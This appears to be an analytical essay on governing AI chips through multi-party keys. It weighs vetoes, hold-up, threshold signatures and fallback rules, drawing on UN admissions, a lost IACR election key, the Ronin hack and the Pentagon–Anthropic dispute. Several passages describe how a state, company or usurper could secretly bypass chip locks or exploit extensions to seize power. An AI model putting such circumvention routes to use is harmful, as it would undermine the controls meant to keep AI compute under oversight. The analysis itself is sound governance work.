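A mutual veto would require the leading state to give up a large advantage, which Aarne and Petrie admit is "a big ask". They expect leaders to prefer a narrower promise, such as not developing technology that would undermine other states' nuclear deterrents. States that are behind have good reason to distrust this offer. By the time some unforeseen technology tested the promise, the leader might be too strong for anyone to enforce it. The weaker states may therefore want to bargain early, while they still have military and economic power.

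A simple model in the same paper illustrates when a leader would agree. Suppose keeping the present balance of power is worth 1, winning an AI race is worth 1.5, and both losing the race and a catastrophe that ruins both sides are worth 0. If a race has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and the leader has an 80% chance of winning otherwise, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader. That is more than 1, so it races. If the chance of catastrophe is 20%, racing is worth only 0.96, so the leader agrees.

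That second result is fragile. It assumes that nobody uses a key for hold-up under the agreement. If the leader expects to lose a tenth of the agreement's value to tariff demands and late signatures, joining is worth 0.9 and it races. The result also assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie concede is unrealistic. If losing is worth 0.3, racing is worth about 1.01, again just enough to keep the leader out. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states which are behind could offer the leader concessions to join. Concessions would then initially flow in the opposite direction from the one supporters of the veto have in mind.

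Hendrycks and colleagues could answer that the leader's rivals can already sabotage it, so it wouldn't be free even without a veto. If there is a one-in-four chance that sabotage leaves the leader with nothing, the value of racing falls from 0.96 to 0.72, and even an agreement that exposes it to some hold-ups looks attractive. So the mutual veto probably depends on the threat of sabotage, at least until the leader has signed.

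A veto could also help a state seize power. Aarne and Petrie describe how a state could secretly bypass the lock on its own chips and then refuse to sign for everyone else's, stopping its rivals' clusters while its own keep running.

### Does the demand concern the risk?

One possible test is whether the demand relates to the danger the key exists to prevent. Under this test, a veto holder could legitimately refuse in order to secure an inspection of a suspected weapons project, but not to gain a concession on steel tariffs.

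The United Nations has tried a rule like this. Its Charter opens membership to any peace-loving state that accepts the Charter's obligations and is able and willing to carry them out. Each permanent member of the Security Council can veto an application. In the 1940s the Soviet Union would vote for some applicants only if others were also admitted, and the General Assembly asked the World Court whether a member was entitled to do this.

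In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that a member that accepted that an applicant met the Charter's conditions could not also demand the admission of another state. The majority reasoned that the Charter's list of conditions was complete. But members could consider any factor that they could connect "reasonably and in good faith" with the conditions, which the judges called very elastic.

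The majority also confined its answer to what members say about their votes. It held that a member's private reasons are "subject to no control", so the opinion did little to constrain a state that voted no without disclosing what it wanted in return. Judge Alejandro Álvarez, who agreed with the result, wrote that in practice states were guided mainly by their own policies. He called voting against an applicant for such reasons an abuse of right, and observed that the only penalty was public disapproval.

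The bargaining continued in 1952, when the Soviet Union vetoed applications from Libya, Japan, Vietnam, Cambodia and Laos within a few days. TIME's *Five More Nyets* reports that during the debate the Soviet delegate, Jacob Malik, repeated an old offer to stop vetoing eight Western-backed applicants, including Austria, Italy and Ireland, if the Council admitted Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Mongolia. The Council refused the offer.

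By December 1955 most members wanted a deal, and the General Assembly endorsed eighteen applicants together. Nationalist China, which still held China's permanent seat, vetoed Mongolia. Taiwan Review published its delegation's speech as *The Package Deal is Blackmail* (1955). The Soviet Union answered China's veto by vetoing Japan. On 14 December the Council recommended the other sixteen with no votes against, and the Assembly admitted them that day. The Soviet Union then proposed admitting Japan and Mongolia together, which shows it had no real objection to Japan, but Japan had to wait another year because of the dispute over Mongolia.

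According to Imseis in *On membership of the United Nations and the State of Palestine*, the package plainly ignored the Court's opinion but also ended a deadlock that had kept out 22 of 31 applicants in ten years. When all sides are already blocking each other, trading unrelated votes can leave nearly everyone better off. Two blocs that had each frozen the other's clusters might need a similar trade, which a strict ban on unrelated conditions would hinder.

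Imseis thinks the opinion did matter in the long run because it helped keep outside conditions out of later decisions. Only five of the 87 applications that have succeeded since 1963 met an objection, but this count leaves out those that failed. When Palestine applied in 2011, the United States opposed it mainly on the ground that it was not a state. Imseis argues that this reading of the Charter was wrong and much narrower than the UN's usual practice. But statehood is one of the Charter's conditions for membership, so a rule against unrelated reasons could not exclude the objection, even if Imseis is right.

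For AI keys, the result of this test depends on how broadly the founding agreement defines their purpose. Suppose the keys exist to prevent anyone from seizing power with AI, and a keyholder demands a copy of the leader's best model. The demand is related to that purpose, since sharing the model would reduce the leader's advantage, but the copy might also be worth billions to the keyholder. If the keys exist only to prevent accidents, the same demand fails the test, because more copies would probably make accidents more likely. A purpose as broad as "preserving the balance of power" would justify almost any demand on the leading state.

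### Would the holder sign if the risk were gone?

A second test is to remove the stated risk and see whether the veto holder then signs. An ally that fears weapons research on a hospital's chips should sign once its inspectors find none. The Soviet offer on Japan failed this test publicly, but few holders are so open about what they want, and a careful one will raise a new worry after each inspection.

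New worries can be genuine, though, especially in AI. Aarne and Petrie note that rules for the chips would have to cover technology "not yet fully understood even by those developing it". A reviewer may discover a question during the first inspection that nobody had thought of, and to outsiders, raising it then looks the same as stalling.

Uncertain evidence also makes a dishonest holder harder to detect. Suppose an honest holder reviews 100 clusters, ten of which are dangerous. Its safety test catches nine of the ten but also flags one in five of the harmless clusters, so it refuses 27 licences, 18 of them by mistake. A dishonest holder runs the same test but also refuses five harmless clusters that passed, because their owners have something it wants. It therefore refuses 23 harmless clusters in total. That number isn't suspicious, because more than one in ten honest holders would refuse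 at least that many by chance.

Publishing the test results would expose this holder, since the five applicants it held up all passed. It could then argue for a stricter test, and it might be right. If missing one dangerous cluster could kill a million people, refusing dozens of harmless ones may be sensible. A large number of mistaken refusals is therefore weak evidence of hold-up. A very cautious holder can also do as much damage as one that wants to be paid.

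### Does the holder treat like requests alike?

Comparing a veto holder's decisions avoids some of these difficulties, because nobody has to know its motives or the right level of caution. If it refuses a rival's cluster on safety grounds but runs a similar one itself, safety is probably not the reason. Such comparisons were useful at the UN, where each side favoured its own bloc's applicants for membership. According to the United Nations yearbook for 1955, the Soviet delegate complained that the United States had opposed the communist applicants because it disapproved of their regimes, a complaint that could also be made about the Soviet Union's own vetoes.

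The comparison needs enough similar requests, however, and there may be only a handful of frontier clusters in the world. Ownership can also be a fair reason to treat two identical clusters differently, since a state may reasonably worry more about 100,000 chips held by a hostile army than about the same chips at a friendly university. A holder that wants to stop everyone can also pass easily. For example, a country with no AI industry could refuse every licence and lose little by doing so.

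Failing one of these tests is therefore stronger evidence of hold-up than passing it is of sincerity, because a holder with good legal advice can pass all three without being sincere. A holder that asks for a tariff cut, still refuses after its stated worry is gone, and approves requests from its friends is almost certainly engaged in hold-up.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The tests are harder to apply when each side says the other is the danger. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and they later fell out over how the military could use its Claude models. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

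In February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security, and the government designated it a "supply chain risk" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The label lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. The government more often applies the label to companies with suspected ties to hostile governments (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*).

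Anthropic's refusal does well on the first two tests. Its conditions concerned the uses it said were dangerous, and there is no report that it also wanted more money or some other favour. It was willing to supply Claude for other military work. Applying the third test would require comparing the terms it gives other governments.

Doing well on the tests suggests that Anthropic was sincere, but not that the decision should have been Anthropic's. The Pentagon's position implies that the law already limits the armed forces and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Anthropic's supporters can answer that "lawful" is a weak safeguard where the law is older than the technology, and that any supplier may decline to sell. A keyholder in a shared scheme would have a stronger claim to decide than Anthropic did, because the participating states would have given it the right to refuse.

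The Pentagon's stated worry was that Anthropic could alter Claude to stop it from doing work the military needed, which is clearly related to supply chain security. The second test helps less here, because dropping the label after Anthropic agreed to all lawful uses would fit a sincere security concern and a hold-up equally well. The agreement would reduce the stated risk by giving Anthropic less reason to interfere with Claude, but it would also give the Pentagon what it had been asking for. A better test would be whether the Pentagon applies the label to other suppliers that can change their software and object to some military uses.

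The Pentagon had relied on two legal grounds, so Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, which reached opposite results. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In early September the Pentagon official Emil Michael said that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun, *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

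On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design. Anthropic disagreed and said it was considering further review. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening what can count as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors with less certainty.

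The rulings concern different laws, so they don't formally conflict, but they show two ways to judge a refusal. The California judge found that the government was punishing Anthropic for its criticism, which is a finding about motive. The Washington majority based its decision on whether the government's fear was reasonable. A tribunal reviewing keyholders' refusals would have to choose between these approaches. It would allow any hold-up with a plausible safety justification if it asked only whether the stated fear was reasonable, but to judge motive it would need evidence that the keyholder has strong reason to hide. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was unusually public, and a judge would have much less evidence if a keyholder made its demands in private.

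## Can a set of keyholders stop a power grab without giving any one of them a veto?

If the chips can run without any one keyholder's signature, nobody has to judge a keyholder's reasons for refusing. This takes more keyholders than required signatures, and each extra keyholder makes it easier for plotters to collect enough signatures for a power grab. A set of keys can guard against both power grabs and holdouts only if every pairing of a group that might plot with a group that might hold out leaves out at least one keyholder.

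### A lost key

The start switch that Sastry and colleagues described requires every keyholder's signature, so any single keyholder can veto. The same is true of a similar scheme by Belfield, mentioned by Ansari, in which every party must approve a large training run before it begins.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research ran its 2025 election on the same principle. Members voted on seven posts using Helios, an online system that encrypts ballots, according to heise online's *WTF*. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and counting the votes required all three parts. This was meant to stop any two trustees from colluding to read ballots or fix the result. Two trustees submitted their parts, but the third, Moti Yung, had permanently lost his, DIGIT reported. Nobody could decrypt the votes, so the association had to hold the election again.

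Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, quotes the association's explanation that losing the key was "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira (2024) had warned a year earlier that election trustees rarely understand their responsibilities clearly. A keyholder for AI chips could also lose a key by accident. If the licence needed every keyholder's signature and there was no backup copy of the key, the cluster would stop.

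For the new vote, the IACR required only two of the three parts. One lost key no longer prevents a count, but two trustees can now collude, as a reader pointed out under Schneier's post. Adding a fourth trustee and requiring three of the four parts would have solved both problems, because two colluders would be one part short and one lost key would still leave enough parts to count the votes.

### When both protections are possible

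The same reasoning works for any set of keyholders. Suppose the designers of a scheme list every grab coalition and every hold-out coalition that they take seriously. They want two things:

- Grab protection: no grab coalition can authorise use by itself.
- Hold-out protection: if any hold-out coalition refuses, the remaining holders can still authorise use.

A rule can both stop a power grab and keep hold-outs from blocking a licence if and only if no grab coalition and hold-out coalition together include every keyholder. The proof assumes only that an extra signature never invalidates a licence.

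Suppose first that some grab coalition G and some hold-out coalition H together include every holder. If H refuses, the remaining holders all belong to G. Hold-out protection requires that these remaining holders can authorise use. But then G can too, because it contains all of them, and grab protection fails. So no rule can provide both protections in this case.

Now suppose there is no such pair. Let the chips accept a licence whenever the signers include everyone outside at least one hold-out coalition. This rule gives hold-out protection directly. A grab coalition G could license the chips on its own only if it included everyone outside some hold-out coalition H. G and H would then together include every keyholder, and we have assumed that no pair does, so the rule also gives grab protection.

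Suppose Ann, Bob and Cho hold the keys, and Ann and Bob might plot together. Stopping their plot means requiring Cho's signature, which gives Cho a veto. If Cho might hold out alone, no rule can guard against both the plot and the holdout. If Bob is the only one who might hold out, a rule that requires only Ann's and Cho's signatures guards against both.

Cryptographers use a similar condition when several parties want to compute something together but some of them may cheat. *Multiparty computation unconditionally secure against Q^2 adversary structures* (Smith and Stiglic, 2018) lists the groups that might cheat and requires that no two of them together include every party, a condition it takes from Hirt and Maurer. Keyholders need separate lists of the groups that might plot together and the groups that might withhold approval together, because the people most likely to join in seizing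 power may not be the ones most likely to join in refusing.

The condition is simpler when only the number of signatures counts. Suppose any group of up to a holders might plot, and any group of up to h might hold out. Then k must be at least a + 1 and at most n − h, which is possible only if

n ≥ a + h + 1.

To withstand two colluding trustees and one lost key, the IACR therefore needed 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 trustees.

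*Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, from the US standards agency NIST, gives matching limits for signature schemes and warns that a higher threshold does not necessarily mean higher security.

To keep any one holder from having a veto, h only needs to be 1. If each holder has one key, this is possible as long as nobody fears a plot by all but one of the keyholders.

### Nine keys

Suppose a country puts its frontier clusters under nine keys. The clusters serve government departments, hospitals and several AI developers. The executive and the AI company that runs the clusters hold two keys each. The legislative majority, the opposition, a trustee appointed by the courts and each of two allied governments hold one.

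The designers fear that the executive, the company and the legislative majority will use the clusters to seize power. These three hold five keys between them, so a licence must require at least six signatures. Outsiders hold the other four keys, and the three would need to bribe or threaten at least one of these outsiders.

| Signatures required | Outsiders the plotters need | Refusals that stop the clusters | Chance that a grab succeeds | Chance of a stoppage at each renewal |
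|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 100% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 34% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.4% | 23% |
| 9 | 4 | 1 | 0.01% | 61% |

The percentages are illustrative and assume that each outsider has a 10% chance of giving in to the plotters, each key has a 10% chance of being withheld for a bad reason at any renewal, and all these events are independent.

If six of the nine signatures are required, the plotters need to bribe only one of the four outsiders, and they can pick whoever is easiest. Freezing the clusters takes four refusals. If seven are required, the plotters need two outsiders, but three refusals are enough for a freeze. Nobody has a veto in either case, since no holder has more than two keys. If eight are required, two refusals are enough for a freeze, so the executive and the company each have a veto.

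The choice between requiring six signatures and seven depends on how often each danger arises. Licences that last three months come up for renewal 80 times in twenty years. Over that time, the illustrative numbers give an average of 0.7 stoppages with six signatures and 4.2 with seven. Requiring seven therefore adds three or four stoppages, but it cuts the chance that an attempted grab succeeds from 34% to 5%. That seems worthwhile if a grab would be permanent and a stoppage lasts a few days, but less so to a hospital that can't read its scans during a stoppage, especially if nobody ever attempts a grab.

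#### The lever that remains

Any group of keyholders that can jointly stop a power grab can also jointly freeze legitimate use. At any threshold of six or more, the five plotters can't unlock the chips with their own signatures. But those five signatures also can't renew a hospital's licence if the four outsiders refuse, so the outsiders can jointly freeze the clusters.

Choosing the keyholders well can therefore prevent any one of them from having leverage, but the outsiders will still have it collectively. The designers can only make it unlikely that they will use it for anything except stopping a power grab. An opposition party, a court's trustee and two foreign governments want different things, so they would find it hard to agree on a joint demand for a tariff cut, and harder to keep it secret.

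The four outsiders might still agree on a more political demand. Suppose the government passes an emergency law that all four consider authoritarian, and they refuse every licence until it repeals the law. The government would call this a hold-up, and the outsiders would say they were preventing a power grab. We can't tell who is right from the number of signatures.

### Keys that move together

The table treats the nine keys as separate decisions, but the executive would presumably use both of its keys the same way, and so would the company. Anyone who can direct several keys counts as one bloc with that many votes, even if different people formally hold them.

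Suppose the two allied governments also act together, leaving six independent bodies, each with the same 10% chances as before. With seven signatures, the chance that a grab succeeds rises from 5% to 11%, because the plotters can now get the two outside signatures they need by winning over the allied bloc. The chance of a stoppage at each renewal rises from 5% to 9%. Freezes also become easier to organise. Of the fifteen pairs among the six bodies, three can stop the clusters if a licence needs six signatures, and twelve can if it needs seven. One of those twelve pairs is the executive and the legislative majority, which often belong to the same party.

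A system with nine keys failed in March 2022 because one company could produce five signatures. Ronin, a payment network for the online game Axie Infinity, released money only when five of its nine validators had signed. The game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of them. According to Ronin's *Back to Building*, Axie DAO ran a fifth, and in November 2021 it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to cope with heavy traffic. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. Hackers who compromised one Sky Mavis employee could therefore produce all five signatures. They took 173,600 ether and $25.5 million in a digital currency pegged to the dollar, and nobody noticed for six days.

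Sky Mavis had set the threshold at five because some validators had trouble keeping up with the network, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). Requiring fewer signatures made the system more reliable, but it also meant the thieves needed fewer. After the theft, the company raised the threshold to eight of nine. Any two refusals then block a payment, so a company with four keys has a veto by itself. Adding independent validators avoids this problem, and Sky Mavis planned to do that too, with a target of 21 within three months.

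Governments can deliberately make keyholders vote as a bloc. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers splitting each state's votes among several independent representatives, but expects that states would want to force their representatives to vote together.

Blocs also change with elections. If the executive's opponents win the legislature, the legislative majority probably won't join the plot, which leaves the plotters with only four keys. If one party then wins both branches, the plotters have five again. The designers have to choose a threshold that works for the worst alignment they expect, because they may not be able to change it later.

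#### Counting signatures by group

A chip can check who signed as well as how many signed. NIST mentions signature schemes that require at least one signer from each of three groups with different roles. With the nine keys, a licence could require six signatures, including at least two from the four outsiders.

The executive, the company and the legislative majority still need two outsiders for a power grab, as they did when any seven signatures were enough. But freezing the clusters now takes four refusals, or three if they all come from outsiders. The executive and the legislative majority can no longer freeze the clusters by themselves, because the six remaining signatures, four of them from outsiders, are enough to keep the clusters running. Only five of the fifteen pairs of bodies can freeze the clusters, down from twelve.

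This rule is weaker against some other plots. If the executive and the company plot without the legislature, they need two outsiders under this rule, but they would need three if a licence took any seven signatures. The designers might accept this because they expect the legislature to join.

### When the danger comes from the company or an ally

If the company is the only suspect, a much lower threshold is enough. The company has two keys, so if five signatures are required, it would have to obtain three more. Freezing the clusters would take five refusals. But the company also runs the machines, and it may find it easier to bypass the lock, which no threshold prevents, than to bribe people for signatures. It might also withhold its own two signatures, for example when a rival developer needs a licence for chips in the same clusters.

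An ally poses a different problem because it might secretly bypass the lock on its own chips and then gain power by refusing to sign. A high threshold makes this easier. If seven signatures are required, the two allied governments can stop the country's clusters when just one other keyholder also refuses, whereas if six are required, they need two others.

Designers who mainly fear the executive therefore want a high threshold and many keys abroad, while those who mainly fear the allies want the opposite. Guarding against both acting together can leave few acceptable designs. Suppose the executive, the company and both allied governments might conspire, perhaps because the allies would get a share of the AI systems. Together they hold six keys, so a licence must require at least seven signatures. The legislative majority, the opposition and the trustee can then freeze the clusters by jointly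 refusing to sign, and the designers have to be confident that these three would not do so for gain.

### What a spare signature is worth

A spare signature should also reduce what keyholders can demand for their consent. Suppose that one operator is indispensable because nobody else can run the cluster, and that five keyholders have one key each. Let 1 be the whole gain from a full licence compared with the fallback. The size of the reduction depends on how one assumes the bargaining works.

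One approach is to look for the *core*, which is the set of divisions of the gain that no group could improve on by making its own deal. Suppose a licence needs three of the five signatures, and a holder called Dana demands a tenth of the gain. The operator and the other four holders can get the whole gain without Dana, so any division that leaves them less than the whole gain is unstable. Dana's share must therefore be zero. The same argument applies to each of the other holders, so the operator keeps everything. This result requires only one spare signature, so it also holds if a licence needs four of the five.

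*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (2009) states the general result that only indispensable parties receive anything in the core. If all five signatures are necessary, the operator and the five holders are all indispensable, and the core includes every way of dividing the gain among them. *Computing the Least-core and Nucleolus for Threshold Cardinality Matching Games* (2014) describes one standard way to choose among these divisions, the nucleolus, which gives indispensable parties equal shares. Each of the six would then receive a sixth, as in the equal-split model.

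When there are more keyholders than required signatures, the holders get more under the Shapley value, which averages what each party adds over every order in which the parties could join. When five signatures are required, each of the six parties again gets 1/6.

With three signatures required, Dana adds something only by arriving fourth, after the operator and exactly two other holders. Dana has a 1/6 chance of arriving fourth. The three earlier arrivals are then a random three of the other five parties, so the chance that the operator is among them is 3/5. Dana's share is

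1/6 × 3/5 = 1/10.

In general, each holder gets k/(n(n + 1)). The results for five holders are:

| | 5-of-5 | 3-of-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Each holder's share in the core | Anything from 0 to 1 | 0 |
| Each holder's Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/10 |
| All five holders' Shapley value | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| The operator's Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/2 |

If 80 is at stake, as in the earlier examples, the five holders together get 67 when all five must sign and 40 when any three signatures are enough. A single veto holder would also get 40 in the equal-split model. By this measure, requiring only three signatures helps the operator considerably but still leaves the holders with a lot of power.

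#### Why the two answers differ

The core assumes that the operator can make the holders compete. If Dana asks for money, the operator turns to someone who asks for less, until the price falls to zero. The Shapley value instead averages Dana's contribution over every order in which the group could form. In some of these orders, Dana joins just when the operator needs one more signature, and gets credit for the whole gain.

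Which answer is more realistic depends on whether the spare signatures are available. An operator with a month left on its licence can ask all five holders and choose the three who ask for the least. If the licence expires tonight and only three holders can be reached, each of the three can demand a lot. Holders who would never sign don't count as spares either. If two of the five want the cluster to fail, the operator needs all three of the others, so each of them has a veto.

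Research on ordinary markets also suggests that the quality of the spare matters. *Bargaining and Exclusion with Multiple Buyers* (Abreu and Manea, 2024) studies a seller who bargains with buyers one at a time and can't serve them all. Suppose the seller has one item, worth 10 to one buyer and 4 to another. When everyone is very patient, the paper's formula gives the seller 5, half of what the item is worth to the first buyer. The second buyer makes no difference, because the seller could get at most 4 by selling to them instead. If the item is worth 8 to the second buyer, the seller gets 8.

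An operator is in a similar position to this seller. It can resist one keyholder's demand only if it can get another signature without giving up too much. The comparison isn't exact, because each sale in the model is worth something by itself, whereas a licence is worth nothing until it has enough signatures.

#### How holders can get the lever back

Suppose three of the five holders agree to sign only together. The other two can't license the cluster without them, so the three have a joint veto. Their signatures are also sufficient, so the operator doesn't need the other two. The Shapley value gives half the gain to the operator and half to the three colluders, so each colluder gets 1/6, the same as if all five had to sign. In the core, the three together can get anything from zero to the whole gain, whereas before their agreement they got nothing.

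A pact between two holders achieves much less. Their combined Shapley value rises from 1/5 to 1/4, but they still get nothing in the core because the operator can use the other three.

Under unanimity, by contrast, holders who merge get less, because an equal split then counts them as one party. Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, derives a general test for when merging benefits the parties under the Shapley value. In this example, merging is profitable when there are spare signatures, because the holders would otherwise compete with each other.

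A threshold gives keyholders a reason to collude that they wouldn't have under unanimity. A k-of-n threshold protects the user from hold-up only while fewer than n − k + 1 holders coordinate their demands. In the nine-key scheme, the user is protected against a group controlling up to three keys if the licence needs six signatures, and up to two if it needs seven.

### Why major states would want a veto anyway

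Aarne and Petrie doubt that the most powerful states would accept a threshold without vetoes. Their basic design requires every approving state to sign each change to the chips' rules. They also consider putting changes to a vote, and think even large multinational companies might negotiate a vote.

Without a veto, a major state would have to trust the others not to write rules against its chips or models. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the others might write such rules over a political disagreement, or to force a leading AI developer to share its technology. If a change needs k = 7 of n = 10 votes, blocking it takes four votes (n − k + 1), not the three that their n − k formula gives.

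The proof earlier in this section shows why such a state won't accept less than a veto. It fears a coalition of all the other members, which only its own refusal could stop. If every major state has the same fear, each of them needs a veto, and the scheme requires unanimity. Unlike states that trust none of their partners, a country that distributes keys among its own institutions may be able to avoid single vetoes, because it doesn't have to fear a plot by all but one of those institutions.

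Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that unanimity has drawbacks. A new safety rule has to satisfy the member most willing to take risks, and with more members, an objection becomes more likely. Agreement also takes longer, which is a problem because AI is changing quickly. To give smaller states a reason to cooperate, Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a group of them share one approval. This would add another veto, and the group would still have to decide how many of its members must agree to use it.

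They do see a way major states might accept being outvoted. A state that doesn't know whether it will be in the minority might value a rule that lets a large majority restrain anyone who becomes too powerful. But the countries that lead in AI can already guess that they would be the target, so this argument will probably appeal more to other countries.

If the old rules can stay in force when the keyholders can't agree on new ones, a major state can block a rule aimed at its own models without being able to shut down another country's hospitals.

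## What should the chips do when the keyholders disagree?

A user who is refused a licence loses only the difference between full use and the fallback, so whoever designs the fallback decides how large the threat can be. Suppose the cluster worth 100 with a full licence gets 20 of that value from small jobs, 50 from running existing AI models, and 30 from research and training new models. If only the small jobs can continue without a licence, the fallback's value F is 20, and a lone veto holder can expect half of the other 80, or 40. If the existing models can keep running too, F is 70, and the holder can expect only half of the remaining 30, or 15.

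A better fallback also helps against a holder that would refuse any payment, because the user loses 30 in a freeze instead of 80. It also encourages people to build. With F at 20, a user facing two veto holders would expect to keep 46.7, so it wouldn't spend 50 on the cluster. With F at 70, the same user would expect to keep 80. Some deals do fail when less is at stake. A rival that gains 40 from a lapse would sell its signature if the user had 80 to lose, but not if the user had 30. The user is still better off, because it loses 30 from the lapse and would have paid 60 for the signature with the lower F.

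The drawback of a fallback is that if it lets a hospital run a model without the keyholders' consent, it also lets anyone else who has the chips do so, including a general planning a coup.

### Stopping the chips or slowing them down

The strictest fallback is to stop all useful work on the chips. In Petrie's design, a chip with no usage allowance left produces wrong answers, so F is 0. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an equally strict default for an international agreement, under which operators would switch off any hardware whose use inspectors couldn't verify. If the checks were reliable, permitted work could continue. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) points out that switching chips off also ends the economic benefits of running existing models, which makes restraint much more expensive.

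Slowing the chips down is milder than shutting them off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences for a set amount of computing work, after which a chip would either shut down or run at reduced capacity. Ansari mentions a RAND design in which an expired licence cuts performance to 1%.

Slowing every chip by the same percentage favours large owners. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at 1% still does as much work as 1,000 chips at full speed, while a hospital with eight chips is left with less than a tenth of one chip's capacity. According to Barnett, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Plotters with a large cluster could therefore keep many slow copies of a powerful model running.

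*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) describes how to slow AI work more selectively. The researchers simulated an Nvidia A100 chip and restricted parts of its memory system. Shrinking one shared cache to an eighth of its capacity cut the chip's speed at processing a prompt by up to 80%, but hardly affected its speed at writing an answer. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing instead. A user could accept the delay or switch to a weaker model. The researchers intend the method for cases where nobody is sure whether an AI system is dangerous, and they leave open who should be able to trigger it.

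Keyholders could tie a cluster's speed to the number of signatures. Suppose the cluster runs at half speed with no signatures and gains a tenth of full speed for each of five keyholders who sign. If its value is proportional to its speed and is 100 at full speed, each signature adds 10. Each keyholder can expect to get 5 of that, for a total of 25. If the cluster instead stayed at half speed until all five signed, they could expect a total of 42. Requiring fewer signatures than there are keyholders might reduce their leverage further, since no single refusal would slow the cluster. The graded rule would also let plotters run the cluster at half speed without any signatures.

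### Replacing the rules or extending them

Aarne and Petrie work out the most detailed procedure for disagreements in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. It concerns rulesets, which are instructions in a chip's firmware about the work it may do. The basic version goes like this:

1. During assembly, the manufacturer gives each chip the public keys of a few "approvers", probably major states or groups of states.
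2. The chip accepts a new ruleset only if all the approvers have signed it.
3. Each ruleset expires after a fixed time, for example three months, which a clock on the device measures. The earliest ones might last a month, so that engineers could correct mistakes quickly.
4. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, can sign an extension of the old ruleset.
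5. If the chip receives neither a new ruleset nor an extension, it locks, or falls back on a simpler and more restrictive set of rules.

The expiry date is meant to make everyone adopt new rules. Without it, an owner could ignore a tighter ruleset and keep using the old one. Step 4 prevents a single refusal from locking every chip on the expiry date.

The extension protects the hospital, but an approver can still refuse to sign a new ruleset. Suppose researchers discover that a common training method is dangerous. A state that profits from the method can block a rule against it, or demand something in return for signing, while the old rules stay in force. Meanwhile, a usurper can do anything the old rules allow. If those rules limit only large training runs, the usurper can use existing models to plan and run a coup.

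Rulesets have one advantage over operating licences. The same ruleset applies to everybody, so an approver that lets it lapse locks its own chips too, whereas a licence for one cluster lets a keyholder harm only that cluster. In the bargaining model, a holder that would lose as much as the user can't extract anything. The advantage disappears if the approver has few AI chips or has secretly bypassed the lock on them.

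#### One signature or a majority?

If one approver can extend the old rules alone, the chips lock only if all of them refuse. But this makes it easy to cheat on a tighter rule. After all the approvers sign a new ruleset, one could secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centres. As Aarne and Petrie point out, the chips there could not detect that a newer ruleset existed. A usurper who already runs an approving government could keep extending the old rules for as long as the chips lasted.

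Chips could prove to inspectors which ruleset they were running, but a state might claim that some had gone missing and move them to a secret site. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key in a secure processor that numbers everything it signs and won't sign two rulesets for the same period, but nobody has worked out the details.

Requiring a majority makes a secret extension harder, because the cheat needs accomplices. But it also makes the chips easier to hold hostage. With three blocs, any two form a majority, so they can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Some people would welcome this, because two weaker blocs could use it to get a fairer share of AI's benefits or stricter safety rules from the leader.

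With only two approvers of a ruleset, an extension must require either one signature or both. Requiring one would let either approver undermine a tighter rule, while requiring both would let either lock everyone's chips by refusing to sign. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty whose executive council would begin with just the United States and China. They would face this problem if they were also the approvers. A third approver that both sides trusted would help more than any change to the voting rule.

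### A licence from any one of several states

Operating licences could be much easier to get than new rulesets. Under Aarne and Petrie's any-of-several rule, if an ally holding out for its tariff cut won't renew the hospital's licence, the hospital can ask another state on the list.

If one signature is enough, a dangerous project needs only one keyholder to approve it by mistake. Suppose each of three states independently has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing a harmless cluster and a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous one. Under a one-signature rule, a harmless cluster has to stop only once in 1,000 applications, but a dangerous one gets a licence 27% of the time. If all three must sign, a harmless cluster has to stop 27% of the time, and a dangerous one gets a licence only once in 1,000 applications.

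The rule still keeps thieves and terrorists from using stolen chips, since no major state is likely to knowingly license them. It does not protect against a usurper who controls one of the licensing states. It might therefore suit small or routine uses, with a stricter rule for very large training runs.

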